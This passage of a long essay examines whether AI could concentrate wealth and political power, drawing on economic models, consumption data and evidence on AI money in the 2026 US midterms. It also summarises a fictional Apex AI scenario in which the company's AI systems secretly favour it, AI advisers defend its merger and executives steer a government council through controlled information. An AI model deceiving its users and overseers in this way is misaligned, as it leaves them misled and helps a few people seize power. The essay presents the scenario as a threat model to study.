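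These are short-run effects. Higher returns encourage investors to add capital, and if capital and labour are the only inputs, wages eventually end up higher than before. If production also needs scarce natural resources, Korinek and Stiglitz show that wages can stay lower permanently. A government could tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but no institution does this between countries.

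Owning natural resources would help only some poor countries. Gulf states are already attracting data centres with their oil. But Trammell and Patel point out that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, their share of world income would probably not exceed 5% for a long time. In practice, foreigners own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

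*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that rich countries might bypass poor ones instead of exploiting them. Colonial powers needed the labour and resources of the places they ruled, but an automated economy might not. The paper considers a less extreme outcome most plausible, in which informal work continues but becomes increasingly cut off from AI-run credit, insurance and logistics. It also describes a hopeful path in which poor countries use AI to skip stages of development. That path is more likely if good AI is cheap, as it would be if many companies competed to supply it.

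The evidence so far is mostly about investment. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, against $9 billion in China, though the Chinese government spent an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Incomes had been converging for the previous 25 years, so AI would have to reverse that trend to widen the gap between countries.

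### Claims on resources in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured much of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent, because other countries could copy its technology but could not use the same sunlight. Davidson is unsure whether the leader could capture a larger share of this energy than its share of world output. If a country with 60% of world output captured 60% of the solar system's energy, its lead would last but not grow.

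*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the first mover would have a large advantage. Its example is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels that orbit the Sun and supply the energy to mine materials and make more panels. In its model, a project that began with $500 million would grow about eightyfold in four years, so a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The owner of the inner panels could also block sunlight from reaching a rival's panels further out.

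One commenter on the post compares today's space industry with a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory. Another doubts that a capable rival would wait even one year to start, let alone four. Davidson replies that growth on Earth might decide the contest before anyone built a swarm. 80,000 Hours notes that a latecomer could use the extra time to design faster probes, and that nobody knows whether an owner could defend distant territory.

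The first steps toward an economy in space are closer. Elon Musk said in February that AI computing can only really grow in space, partly because utilities can't build power stations fast enough (Fortune, 2026). According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, the main argument for putting computers in orbit is that solar panels there get stronger and more constant sunlight. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, according to an interview published by Forethought. That would give SpaceX control of the launches every competitor in space needs, but not ownership of anything beyond the Earth.

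### The Apex AI scenario

80,000 Hours illustrates extreme concentration with a fictional American company called Apex AI. The table separates the steps in this scenario that depend on economics from those that depend on politics or deception.

| Year | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex's AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists, and rivals follow within months | Technology and economics |
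| 2029 | The US government puts all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats | Politics |
| 2032 | AI replaces many workers, and AI companies provide most federal tax revenue | Economics |
| 2032 | The president drops a plan to block Apex's merger with a rival, Paradox AI, after the council's models predict disaster | Politics and deception |
| 2032 | AI systems built by Apex secretly favour the company, and people's AI advisers defend the merger | Deception |
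| 2035 | The American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated | Economics, and politics that keep technology from spreading |
| 2035 | Apex and Paradox executives steer the council by controlling the information it receives | Deception |

The economic steps alone would not put Apex in charge. If the United States started with a quarter of world output and tripled its output while other countries' output stayed the same, its share would rise to half, the point at which Davidson thinks a country could begin to outgrow the others. This would take growth of about 20% a year from 2029. Even then, the wealth would belong to many American companies and investors. Apex holds only three of the council's nine seats, so the other six members could outvote it if they had honest advice.

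In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who wrote the scenario, describes a version in which elections continue and most people get richer. Voters choose whichever candidate offers them the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in. For this to happen, the oligarchs still have to turn their money into control over government and voters have to let them, but no AI has to be secretly disloyal.

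## Whether an economy with few buyers can keep going

A common objection to this argument is that companies need customers. If AI took away most people's wages, they could no longer buy what the machines made, and the owners' profits would disappear too. Martin Ford made this case in his book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, arguing that an economy built on mass-market production must decline once automation spreads through the job market. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas quotes Ford and tests his argument with a simple model.

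Even if Ford is right, companies would still have a reason to automate. A company that replaces 1,000 workers earning $50,000 each saves $50 million a year in wages. It loses only what those workers used to spend on its own products, which is usually very little, and other companies lose the rest of their spending. No single owner has a reason to prevent the slump Ford predicts, so owners would have to act together to keep people in paid work.

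### An island with ten owners

Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where everyone eats fish and coconuts. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders and spend all their pay. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves, the fishers move to the coconut groves, and workers may be better off because fish is cheaper. Then a machine takes over the coconut harvest too, and the workers have no other jobs. The machines could now supply 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200 and nobody else has any money.

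In the model behind this story, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. Economists call this fraction the marginal propensity to consume. Labour's share of income starts at 60%, so the average for the whole economy, *m*, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. People also do some baseline spending, *B*, that doesn't depend on their income. Companies produce only what people buy, so output *Y* equals total spending:

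*Y* = *B* + *mY*, which gives *Y* = *B*/(1 − *m*)

With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100. Then AI cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers *m* to 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output drops to 40/0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline rises only to 40, output falls once labour's share drops below about 57%. If it rises to 80, output doesn't fall even if workers earn nothing. American employees' share of national income has dropped by more than eight percentage points since 1980 while output kept growing, so over decades people have found far more new things to buy than the example allows.

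### What happens to the money owners don't spend

In this version of the model, the owners' savings are never lent or spent. In a real economy, somebody usually borrows savings to build something, and that spending supports output just as consumer spending does. Imas therefore adds investment in a second version. Investment starts at 15% of output, and after the collapse in wages it would have to exceed 50% to keep output at 100. Interest rates would have to fall to encourage that much borrowing. If they can't fall far enough, companies cut investment as well, and output ends up at about 37.

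So output falls only if owners have all they want and their savings don't become investment. When owners have all they want, their savings are less likely to become investment, since nobody builds a factory unless somebody will eventually want what it helps to make.

Some evidence suggests that rich people spend a smaller fraction of their wealth than others do. A Federal Reserve note (2025) found that growing wealth concentration had lowered the fraction of their wealth that Americans spend, which helps explain the weak recovery after the 2008 recession. But people who spend only a small fraction of their wealth can still want to buy more.

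Imas thinks output is unlikely to fall. He expects automation to arrive gradually, and governments to respond before the economy shrinks. He also doubts that owners would run out of things to want, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and AI might offer owners treatments to extend their lives. Money saved through automation could pay to develop such products. Weak demand would then slow the growth from AI but not reverse it.

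The history of lighting shows how hard it is to tell when people have had enough of something. Between 1800 and the 1990s, the real price of light fell by a factor of about 40,000. Imas uses lighting as an example of a want with a limit, because it became a tiny part of the economy. A commenter on his essay replies that light use per person rose about 13,000-fold. On those figures, each person spent about a third as much on light, which left money for other things.

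### Which owners need a middle class

Some owners need many well-paid customers and others don't. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy where this difference determines what the owners want from the government.

People in the model buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by hand. Each good also has one owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, with a modern technique that costs less per unit but needs a fixed number of skilled staff, however much the factory sells. Mass production is therefore profitable only if enough people can afford the good. AI replaces the skilled staff, which saves each owner money but also removes the middle class that bought the less basic goods.

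In an illustrative economy of 100 people, everyone earns $100 from unskilled work, and 40 of them earn another $50 from skilled work. Every good sells for $10, because a factory owner can't charge more than it costs to make the good by hand. Factories make each unit for $5. Everyone can afford goods 1 to 10, but only the skilled workers can afford goods 11 to 15. Each of the fifteen factories also pays its skilled staff $133 in total, so the owner of a factory making one of goods 1 to 10 earns 100 × $5 − $133 = $367, and the owner of a factory making one of goods 11 to 15 earns 40 × $5 − $133 = $67.

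| Policy | Profit of each owner of goods 1–10 | Profit of the owner of good 15 | Profit of all owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI blocked | $367 | $67 | $4,000 |
| AI, no basic income | $500 | $0 | $5,000 |
| AI, basic income from a 33% profit tax | $333 | $0 | $4,000 |
| AI, basic income from a 67% profit tax | $167 | $167 | $2,500 |

The owners of basic goods want AI without a basic income, because they no longer pay skilled staff and even the poorest people still buy their products. The owner of good 15 does best with a 67% tax that funds a $50 payment to everyone, because all 100 people can then afford good 15. If the government can't collect that much, this owner would rather have AI blocked. At a 33% tax, each person gets only $20, which is enough to buy goods 11 and 12 but not good 15.

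The outcome depends on how owners influence policy. In Saint-Paul's first version, one owner's interests decide policy, much as the middle voter's would in an election. An owner high on the ladder would choose AI with a basic income, or block AI if taxes can't go high enough. In his second version, owners offer money to a self-interested policymaker, who chooses the policy that brings in the most. In the example, AI without a basic income raises the profits of the ten basic-goods owners by $1,333 in total and costs the other five $333, so the ten can outbid the five. Saint-Paul proves that if lobbying also sets the tax, there is no basic income.

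Public pressure for redistribution can reverse these alliances. If the owners expect AI to bring a tax above 33%, their total profits are higher without AI, and the owners of basic goods pay to have it blocked. Some owners further up would welcome AI, because the basic income would bring them customers. Owners could also block AI if they valued staying in business for its own sake. In the example, each would have to value it at more than $200, since blocking AI keeps five more of them in business.

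Total output can fall in this model even though owners spend all their profits, because buying power moves from people who want factory-made goods to owners who want handmade ones. The handmade goods are further up the ladder, and workers make them by hand because too few people want them. With AI blocked, the 100 people buy 1,200 factory-made goods and the owners buy 400 handmade ones, for a total of 1,600. With AI and no basic income, the numbers are 1,000 and 500, so the total falls to 1,500. With the 67% tax, it rises to 1,750.

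Saint-Paul's model is a good answer to the idea that owners would protect the middle class out of self-interest, since only some owners would gain from doing so and the others might outbid them. But it assumes that AI replaces only skilled work. If machines did the unskilled work too, even the owners who sell basic goods would lose their customers, and they might have to reconsider a basic income.

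### When low wages shrink saving

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, also ask whether people could lose the means to buy what smart machines produce. In their model, this can happen under some conditions, but the mechanism is almost the opposite of Imas's, because the economy ends up with too little savings rather than more than it can use.

In the model, each person works when young and lives on savings when old, so the wages of the young pay for the next generation's machines. Some workers write software and others provide personal services. As software becomes longer-lasting, programmers at first earn more, because their work keeps its value. Later, the stock of old code reduces the need for new programming, which lowers programmers' pay. Many move into services, which lowers pay there too. Young people then save less, so the economy has fewer machines, which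 lowers wages further.

Imas describes a simulation with a low saving rate, in which the fraction of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 0.7. National income first rises by 7.8% but ends up 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock falls by 65% and wages by 25%. With a much higher saving rate, the same rise in code survival makes people permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found in *Robots* that a large advance can help people in the long run even where a small one harms them.

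Extreme concentration of wealth makes this kind of decline less likely. The decline happens because retired owners spend their capital and young workers can't afford to replace it. A family that lives off a small part of its fortune and puts the rest in a trust does the saving that workers no longer do. Imas points out that in a model where people live forever, a shortage of capital corrects itself because it raises the return on saving. A dynasty that reinvests for generations behaves much like the people in that model. If heirs spent freely, the decline would become more likely again. Each period also lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have a long time to notice.

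### How an economy could grow without mass consumers

The ten owners on Imas's island could use their idle machines for something other than food. They might order larger houses, a harbour, an observatory and armed boats to guard them, then more machines to build these faster. They wouldn't need the hundred workers as customers for any of this. The island's economy could grow as long as the owners kept thinking of projects.

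In a modern economy, the equivalent orders would be for data centres, power stations, medical research, private security and luxury goods. Companies can also buy from each other, as when a mine buys robots and the robot maker buys metal from the mine. These purchases are already large, as Nvidia's sales show, but the buyers of its chips still expect to earn the money back from a wide range of customers.

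The investment that Imas's second model needs would suit a rapidly growing economy. If capital is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, investing half of output makes the capital stock grow by almost 12% a year. That would be far too much investment for an economy with nothing new to build, but robots that can build more robots might offer enough profitable projects. The owners would still need a reason to want this growth, such as longer lives, more influence or a larger fortune than their rivals.

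Companies would produce different things as their buyers changed. Research is especially sensitive to who the buyers are, because sales must cover its large fixed cost. Suppose one treatment would help 1,000 people who can each pay $10 million, and another would help a million people who can each pay $100. The first has a market of $10 billion and the second has a market of $100 million, so a company would choose the first if both cost the same to develop. Other people might still benefit from that treatment later if it was cheap to copy and useful for ordinary illnesses.

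Companies would probably still sell basic goods such as food and clothing to everyone else. As the earlier accounting showed, if total income grew enough, the bottom half could have more to spend than before even with a much smaller share of it. But the bottom half would become a small part of the market, and companies would design few new products for them.

### Paying more for land, energy and computing

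The owners' spending would affect everyone else mainly by raising the price of things that are hard to make more of. If the supply of electricity is fixed and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on it, then when workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%, their share of the electricity falls by the same amount. The supply would have to grow twelvefold for them to have as much as before.

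Computing works in a similar way, because the same chips can run a health adviser for a patient or a research project for an investor. If the research is worth $20 an hour to the investor, the patient has to pay about $20 too, even if the chips cost only $1 an hour to run. The price of using AI could then stay well above the cost of running it until companies had built enough chips for both uses.

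Cheaper goods would make up for some of this. The average American household spent about 28% of its budget on shelter and utilities in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). If AI cut the price of everything else by 90%, the other $72 of every $100 the household used to spend would fall to $7.20. Shelter and utilities could then cost 3.3 times as much before the household was worse off. If its income also halved, they could rise by only about 53% before it was worse off.

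Shelter is less at risk than that calculation suggests, because robots could make buildings cheaper and data centres don't have to be near cities. Investors can also build more power stations, so energy prices would rise most if the owners' demand grew faster than supply. Land that people need for food or housing would be a more lasting problem if owners came to want it for other purposes. If the owners on the island bought the beach, for example, the workers could no longer go back to fishing by hand.

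There is little sign of this in household budgets so far. Average spending on rent rose by 10.8% in 2025 and spending on utilities by 4.1%, while consumer prices rose by 2.6%. The spending figures reflect changes in how much people bought as well as in prices, and they don't separate the effect of data centres from other causes.

### How much of American consumption the rich account for

Estimates of how much consumer spending the top tenth of American earners do range from less than a quarter to almost half.

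| Estimate | Period | Top tenth's share |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics, original method | Mid-2025 | 49.2% |
| Moody's Analytics, adjusted for taxes | 2025 | 45.8% |
| Government survey combined with national accounts | 2023 | 25.7% |
| Government household survey | 2024 | 22.9% |

The highest figure, from Moody's, became famous after Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Horwich (2026) explains in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* that Moody's uses Federal Reserve data on wealth to estimate how much each income group saves, subtracts that from the group's after-tax income, and counts the rest as spending. Because Moody's doesn't observe what people buy, any error in estimating income or saving becomes an error in its estimate of spending.

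The economist Antoine Levy thinks the result is implausible. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), he points out that most estimates give the top tenth 30 to 37% of income after taxes and benefits. Since they save more of their income than other people, their share of spending should be even lower. Rich people can also spend by selling shares or borrowing against them, so their share of income doesn't strictly limit their share of spending. But if the top tenth receives 37% of income and households as a whole save 5%, the top tenth would have to spend about 18% more than its income every year to do 45.8% of the spending.

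The government survey has the opposite problem. It now captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because the two define spending differently, and the richest people are the most reluctant to answer. Hoham and Yang found in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility* that the top fifth receives about 47% of income in this survey, but 60% in a Federal Reserve survey that covers rich households better. The combined estimate adjusts for missing spending at the top but still starts from the same survey. The true share is probably around 30%, well below the figure in the headlines.

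Researchers also disagree about whether the share is growing. In the Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives republished, Moody's chief economist Mark Zandi said he was more confident that the share had risen a lot over the past 30 to 35 years than he was about its level. Hoham and Yang used a similar method and found a modest increase for the top fifth, from 53% of spending in the 1990s to 57% since 2020. The combined government estimate for the top tenth was slightly higher in 2000 than in 2023. In the latest household survey, for 2025, the top fifth did about 39% of the spending.

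The evidence for a recent divergence is somewhat stronger. *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2026) found that households earning more than $125,000 had driven the growth in retail spending since 2023, and that much of the spending gap between them and lower earners opened that year. From 2018 to early 2022, spending had mostly grown faster among lower earners. The gap may have been narrowing by August 2026, according to *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026), though poorer households' use of credit could be hiding the real trend.

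Purchasing power also includes investment, so the top tenth could account for 30% of consumption and still decide where most of the money for new data centres goes.

The spending of the rich increasingly depends on the value of their shares. *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* (Zandi, 2026) estimates that American shares, most of which belong to the top tenth of households, have gained about $40 trillion in four years, led by AI companies. Zandi worries that a fall in AI share prices would make these households cut back while everyone else has little room to spend more. Hoham and Yang tested this by simulating the economy with the wealth distributions of 1998 and 2022. With the more concentrated distribution, a year without investment returns reduced consumption by more, while a weak job market reduced it by less. Both differences were small, so the American economy still depends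 on many buyers.

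## What money buys in politics

People who own most of an economy still need officials to make laws that suit them, or at least to leave their fortunes alone. The argument's fifth premise is that money can buy this. Political scientists have tested the idea for decades, mostly in the United States, and the midterm elections of November 2026 gave them a first large case of AI money in politics to study.

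### Six channels of influence

Campaign spending pays mainly for advertising, and extra advertising moves few votes. Levitt (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that differences in their appeal would mostly cancel out. An extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. Candidates with more money do tend to win, but partly because donors like to back likely winners.

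A randomised experiment provides strong evidence that donations also buy access to legislators. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a campaigning organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were campaign donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Legislators and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when told the visitors were donors. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

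Money spent on lobbying pays for professionals who follow bills, meet officials and draft legal text. Its effect is hard to measure because companies usually lobby where they already have a chance, and their opponents lobby too. Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying by American energy companies changed a policy's chance of passing only very slightly, yet earned an average return of over 130%. Such a small change can still be profitable when the stakes are high. For example, if a rule is worth $1 billion to a company, spending $1 million to raise its chance of passing by a quarter of a percentage point brings in $2.5 million on average.

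Companies also hire former officials. Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had hired a former Army secretary two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator earned 24% less after that senator left office. They still had their expertise, so clients must have been paying for the connection. It is much harder to show that officials favour a possible future employer while still in government.

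The owner of a newspaper, television channel or social network can decide what its audience sees. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared American towns that got Fox News on cable early with towns that got it later. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that already had the channel. The effect is small, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 election, by only 537 votes.

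Research funding can influence what officials believe. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues (2013) examined reviews of whether sugary drinks lead to weight gain. Ten of twelve conclusions by authors without ties to the food industry linked the two, while five of six by authors with such ties called the evidence insufficient. A funder can produce this pattern without dictating results, by choosing researchers who already tend to favor its position. AI companies have ties to economists too. Restrepo, for example, advises Anthropic, though his results do little to promote the company.

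Finally, a company can threaten to invest somewhere else. When Amazon invited bids for a second headquarters in 2017, 238 cities and regions applied, many of them offering tax breaks. Threatening to build a data centre elsewhere is less effective, since few people work in one and a town that turns it away loses mainly tax revenue. But owners could still threaten to leave after full automation, when workers could no longer use strikes as leverage.

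### Whose wishes predict American policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to measure directly how much influence the rich have overall, which studies of single channels can't show. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of Americans at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and with the positions of powerful interest groups.

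Gilens and Page found that middle-income support predicted policy quite well on its own, but its effect almost disappeared once their model included the views of high earners and the positions of interest groups. The coefficient fell from 0.64 to 0.03. High earners' views continued to matter: the government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five high earners supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Business groups also had substantial influence, while mass-membership groups had little or none.

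The statistics are too weak to support newspaper reports that America was an oligarchy. Middle-income people and high earners mostly want the same policies, so the model behind those reports has little information for separating the two groups' influence. Bashir (2015) ran simulations and found that a model like this tends to underestimate the middle group's influence by a wide margin. He also pointed out that the original model explains only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes.

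Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found only 185 cases in which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The high earners got their way in 53% of them, or about 98 cases to 87, a gap that coin tosses would often produce.

Enns (2015) raised a different objection, that officials who listened only to high earners could still mostly adopt what middle-income people liked best. If high earners supported every proposal ten points more than middle-income people did, for example, the two groups would rank the proposals in the same order. Gilens and Page reply that ordinary people then get what they want only by coincidence. That coincidence could end if AI replaced most paid work. High earners today live largely on their pay, like most other people, and have some of the same reasons to care about jobs and taxes on wages. A small group living entirely on capital would have fewer of those reasons.

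The study also provides little evidence about billionaires. Surveys reach too few of the very rich, so Gilens and Page used households at the 90th percentile of income. Such a household made about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is not enough to hire a private lobbyist.

### Why so little money goes into elections

Companies spend far less on politics than we would expect if money bought policy easily. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) noted that candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the American elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending around $2 trillion a year. They reviewed nearly forty studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the results, donations had no significant effect or appeared to work in the wrong direction. They concluded that most donors, whose average individual gift was $115, give because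 they like taking part in politics.

The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling opened the way for super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By mid-October 2026, 40 donors had given $2.4 billion, according to a count by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cited in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026). Elon Musk gave $436 million, more than the ten largest donors combined gave in the 2018 cycle, according to *$1.4 billion in dark money* (Legum, 2026). By Steinhorn's count, Musk's candidates won one of the 21 races he spent money on.

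Political spending can also be low because each company leaves it to others. Suppose $5 million of lobbying would win an industry a change in the law worth $1 billion. If the industry has 1,000 equal firms, each would gain only $1 million, so none would pay for the lobbying alone. A firm with a tenth of the industry would gain $100 million, so it would be willing to pay the full amount itself. The concentration of ownership that AI might bring would therefore make lobbying more worthwhile, even if each dollar spent were no more effective than before.

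Chamon and Kaplan (2013) argue that a group can also influence a politician by threatening to fund an opponent, and may never have to spend the money. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, seems to work partly this way. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) thinks much of its power comes from legislators' fear of it, which it encourages by advertising how often its candidates win. Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races in 2026. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

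### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI donors copied Fairshake's model. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), Molly White, who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, one of the two rival networks that dominated, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook for AI. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million.

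The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First's candidate lost even though it spent nearly twice as much, but Leading the Future did not get a critic of regulation. Leading the Future may still have gained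 something if other state legislators now expect an expensive fight whenever they write an AI law, though one primary isn't enough evidence to tell whether they do.

After that race, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. The most they spent on a candidate in those races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews something to campaign on. But some of it had gone to Graham's primary runoff, which she won.

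On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This is good evidence that money can't easily overcome strong local opposition, but places that hold such votes probably already had strong opposition. A company that loses a local vote can also build elsewhere.

Losses like Graham's don't show that the money had no effect. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the election as a sweeping win for Democrats, and many Republicans, including some from each AI camp, would probably have lost even without AI money. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on a challenger who lost to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, but in Colorado a Democrat supported by AI-safety donors unseated a Republican. When rich donors oppose each other, some of them are bound to lose, and we can learn little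 from the result about what they could do if they agreed.

The best-known tally also exaggerates the failure. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, and that $74.7 million had backed losers. But $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race. Without Ohio, more of the money in those races backed winners than losers.

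The Bores race shows that some of the money in the 2026 elections supported regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, said in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He was wrong about those elections, but his claim could become true if the owners who now favour regulation change their minds, since the public doesn't control which side they fund.

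These sums were tiny compared with the fortunes behind the industry. The whole $79 million is less than 0.02% of the $433 billion that Anthropic's employees and founders held when its shares began trading. If they spent 1% of that, or $4.3 billion, on an election, they would spend well above what the 40 largest donors gave in 2026. We can't infer from the midterms what spending on that scale would do. Levitt's result suggests that the extra advertising would win few votes, but it comes from ordinary House races and might not apply to a campaign that bought up most of the airtime.

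### Why the totals differ

Reports of AI election spending range from about $50 million to hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly because they cover different groups and dates.

| Amount | What it covers | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, congressional primaries | The 2026 primaries |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, House and Senate races | 3 November 2026 |
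| Over $100 million | Eight large crypto and AI super PACs, congressional races | 28 July 2026 |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs, House and Senate races | 3 November 2026 |

The first figure comes from Sledge, the second and fourth from White, and the third from a campaign group that Steinhorn cites. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported a total in the hundreds of millions for the whole sector, which is much more than AI super PACs spent on Congress alone.

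Figures for individual races also differ. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, while Sataua's figures add up to about $23 million. For Graham, White reported nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the election, while Sataua's $4.8 million includes spending by a super PAC that promotes data centres. Late filings and different choices about which committees to count may explain these gaps.

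White's total also appears to lean towards the Democrats, with $50.2 million benefiting them and $28.8 million benefiting Republicans. Nearly all of the difference comes from the Bores race, because it was a Democratic primary and money spent for or against Bores helped a Democrat.

The $79 million leaves out some political spending by the same donors. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and ended the cycle with just over $20 million. If it received the full $100 million, it alone spent about as much as the federal total for all AI super PACs. Some of its spending may have gone to state elections, where AI super PACs were also active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Legum traced another $1.4 billion in the midterms to non-profits that don't disclose their donors, and nobody outside them knows how much came from people in AI.

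### Lobbying and the laws it changed

AI companies' lobbying is growing quickly from a low base. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Nvidia earns that much profit in about fifteen minutes. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

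Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current session, and about half aim to reduce its harms. The industry has mainly asked for a federal law that overrides state rules on AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a provision from a budget bill. Leading the Future, a well-funded super PAC, was still asking for a national standard when the midterms came, so neither it nor years of lobbying had yet won its donors the law they most wanted.

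Companies have done better with decisions that attract less attention. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's older theory that business tends to beat ordinary citizens when a dispute involves few people and the public hardly notices. Export rules for chips are close to that kind of dispute, unlike a vote on a data centre next to someone's house. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pressed him in person for looser rules.

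Some of this access costs almost nothing. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes the G7 summit in June 2026, where the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat on either side of Trump and Amodei sat next to the French president. Governments invite these executives because they control a technology that every country wants, and lobbying reports don't record the influence this gives them.

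Bores's RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Tech companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken the bill before signing it, and the version she agreed to in December cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. She also wanted the law to resemble California's, so lobbying was not the only reason for the changes.

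## Whether citizens keep power when the state no longer needs their work

Citizens could lose political power even if no company funded a campaign or hired a lobbyist. Governments can't ignore people for long because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This gives ordinary people leverage, the ability to make rulers or owners listen by withholding something they want. If machines did the work and the fighting, people would have much less to withhold.

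### Why rulers shared power

In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that European elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would use it to tax them, because the elites feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with promises alone. Crowds can threaten a government only at certain moments, such as during a slump, so an elite that promises them higher spending can break the promise once they have gone home. The vote made the promise credible because it let citizens decide later policy themselves.

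Suppose a country's output is 100 a year, of which the elite gets 60 and the citizens get 40. With the vote, citizens would use taxes to raise their income to 55. A revolution would permanently destroy half of output and give them the remaining 50. Without the vote, suppose they can threaten revolution in only one year out of five, and the elite raises their income to 55 in those years but leaves it at 40 in the others. They would then average 43, less than the 50 from a revolution, so they would do better to revolt while they can. With the vote, they get 55 every year and have no reason to revolt, and the elite keeps 45 instead of losing everything.

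The elite could also stop a revolt by force. In this example, giving citizens the vote costs the elite 15 a year, so it prefers force only if force costs less.

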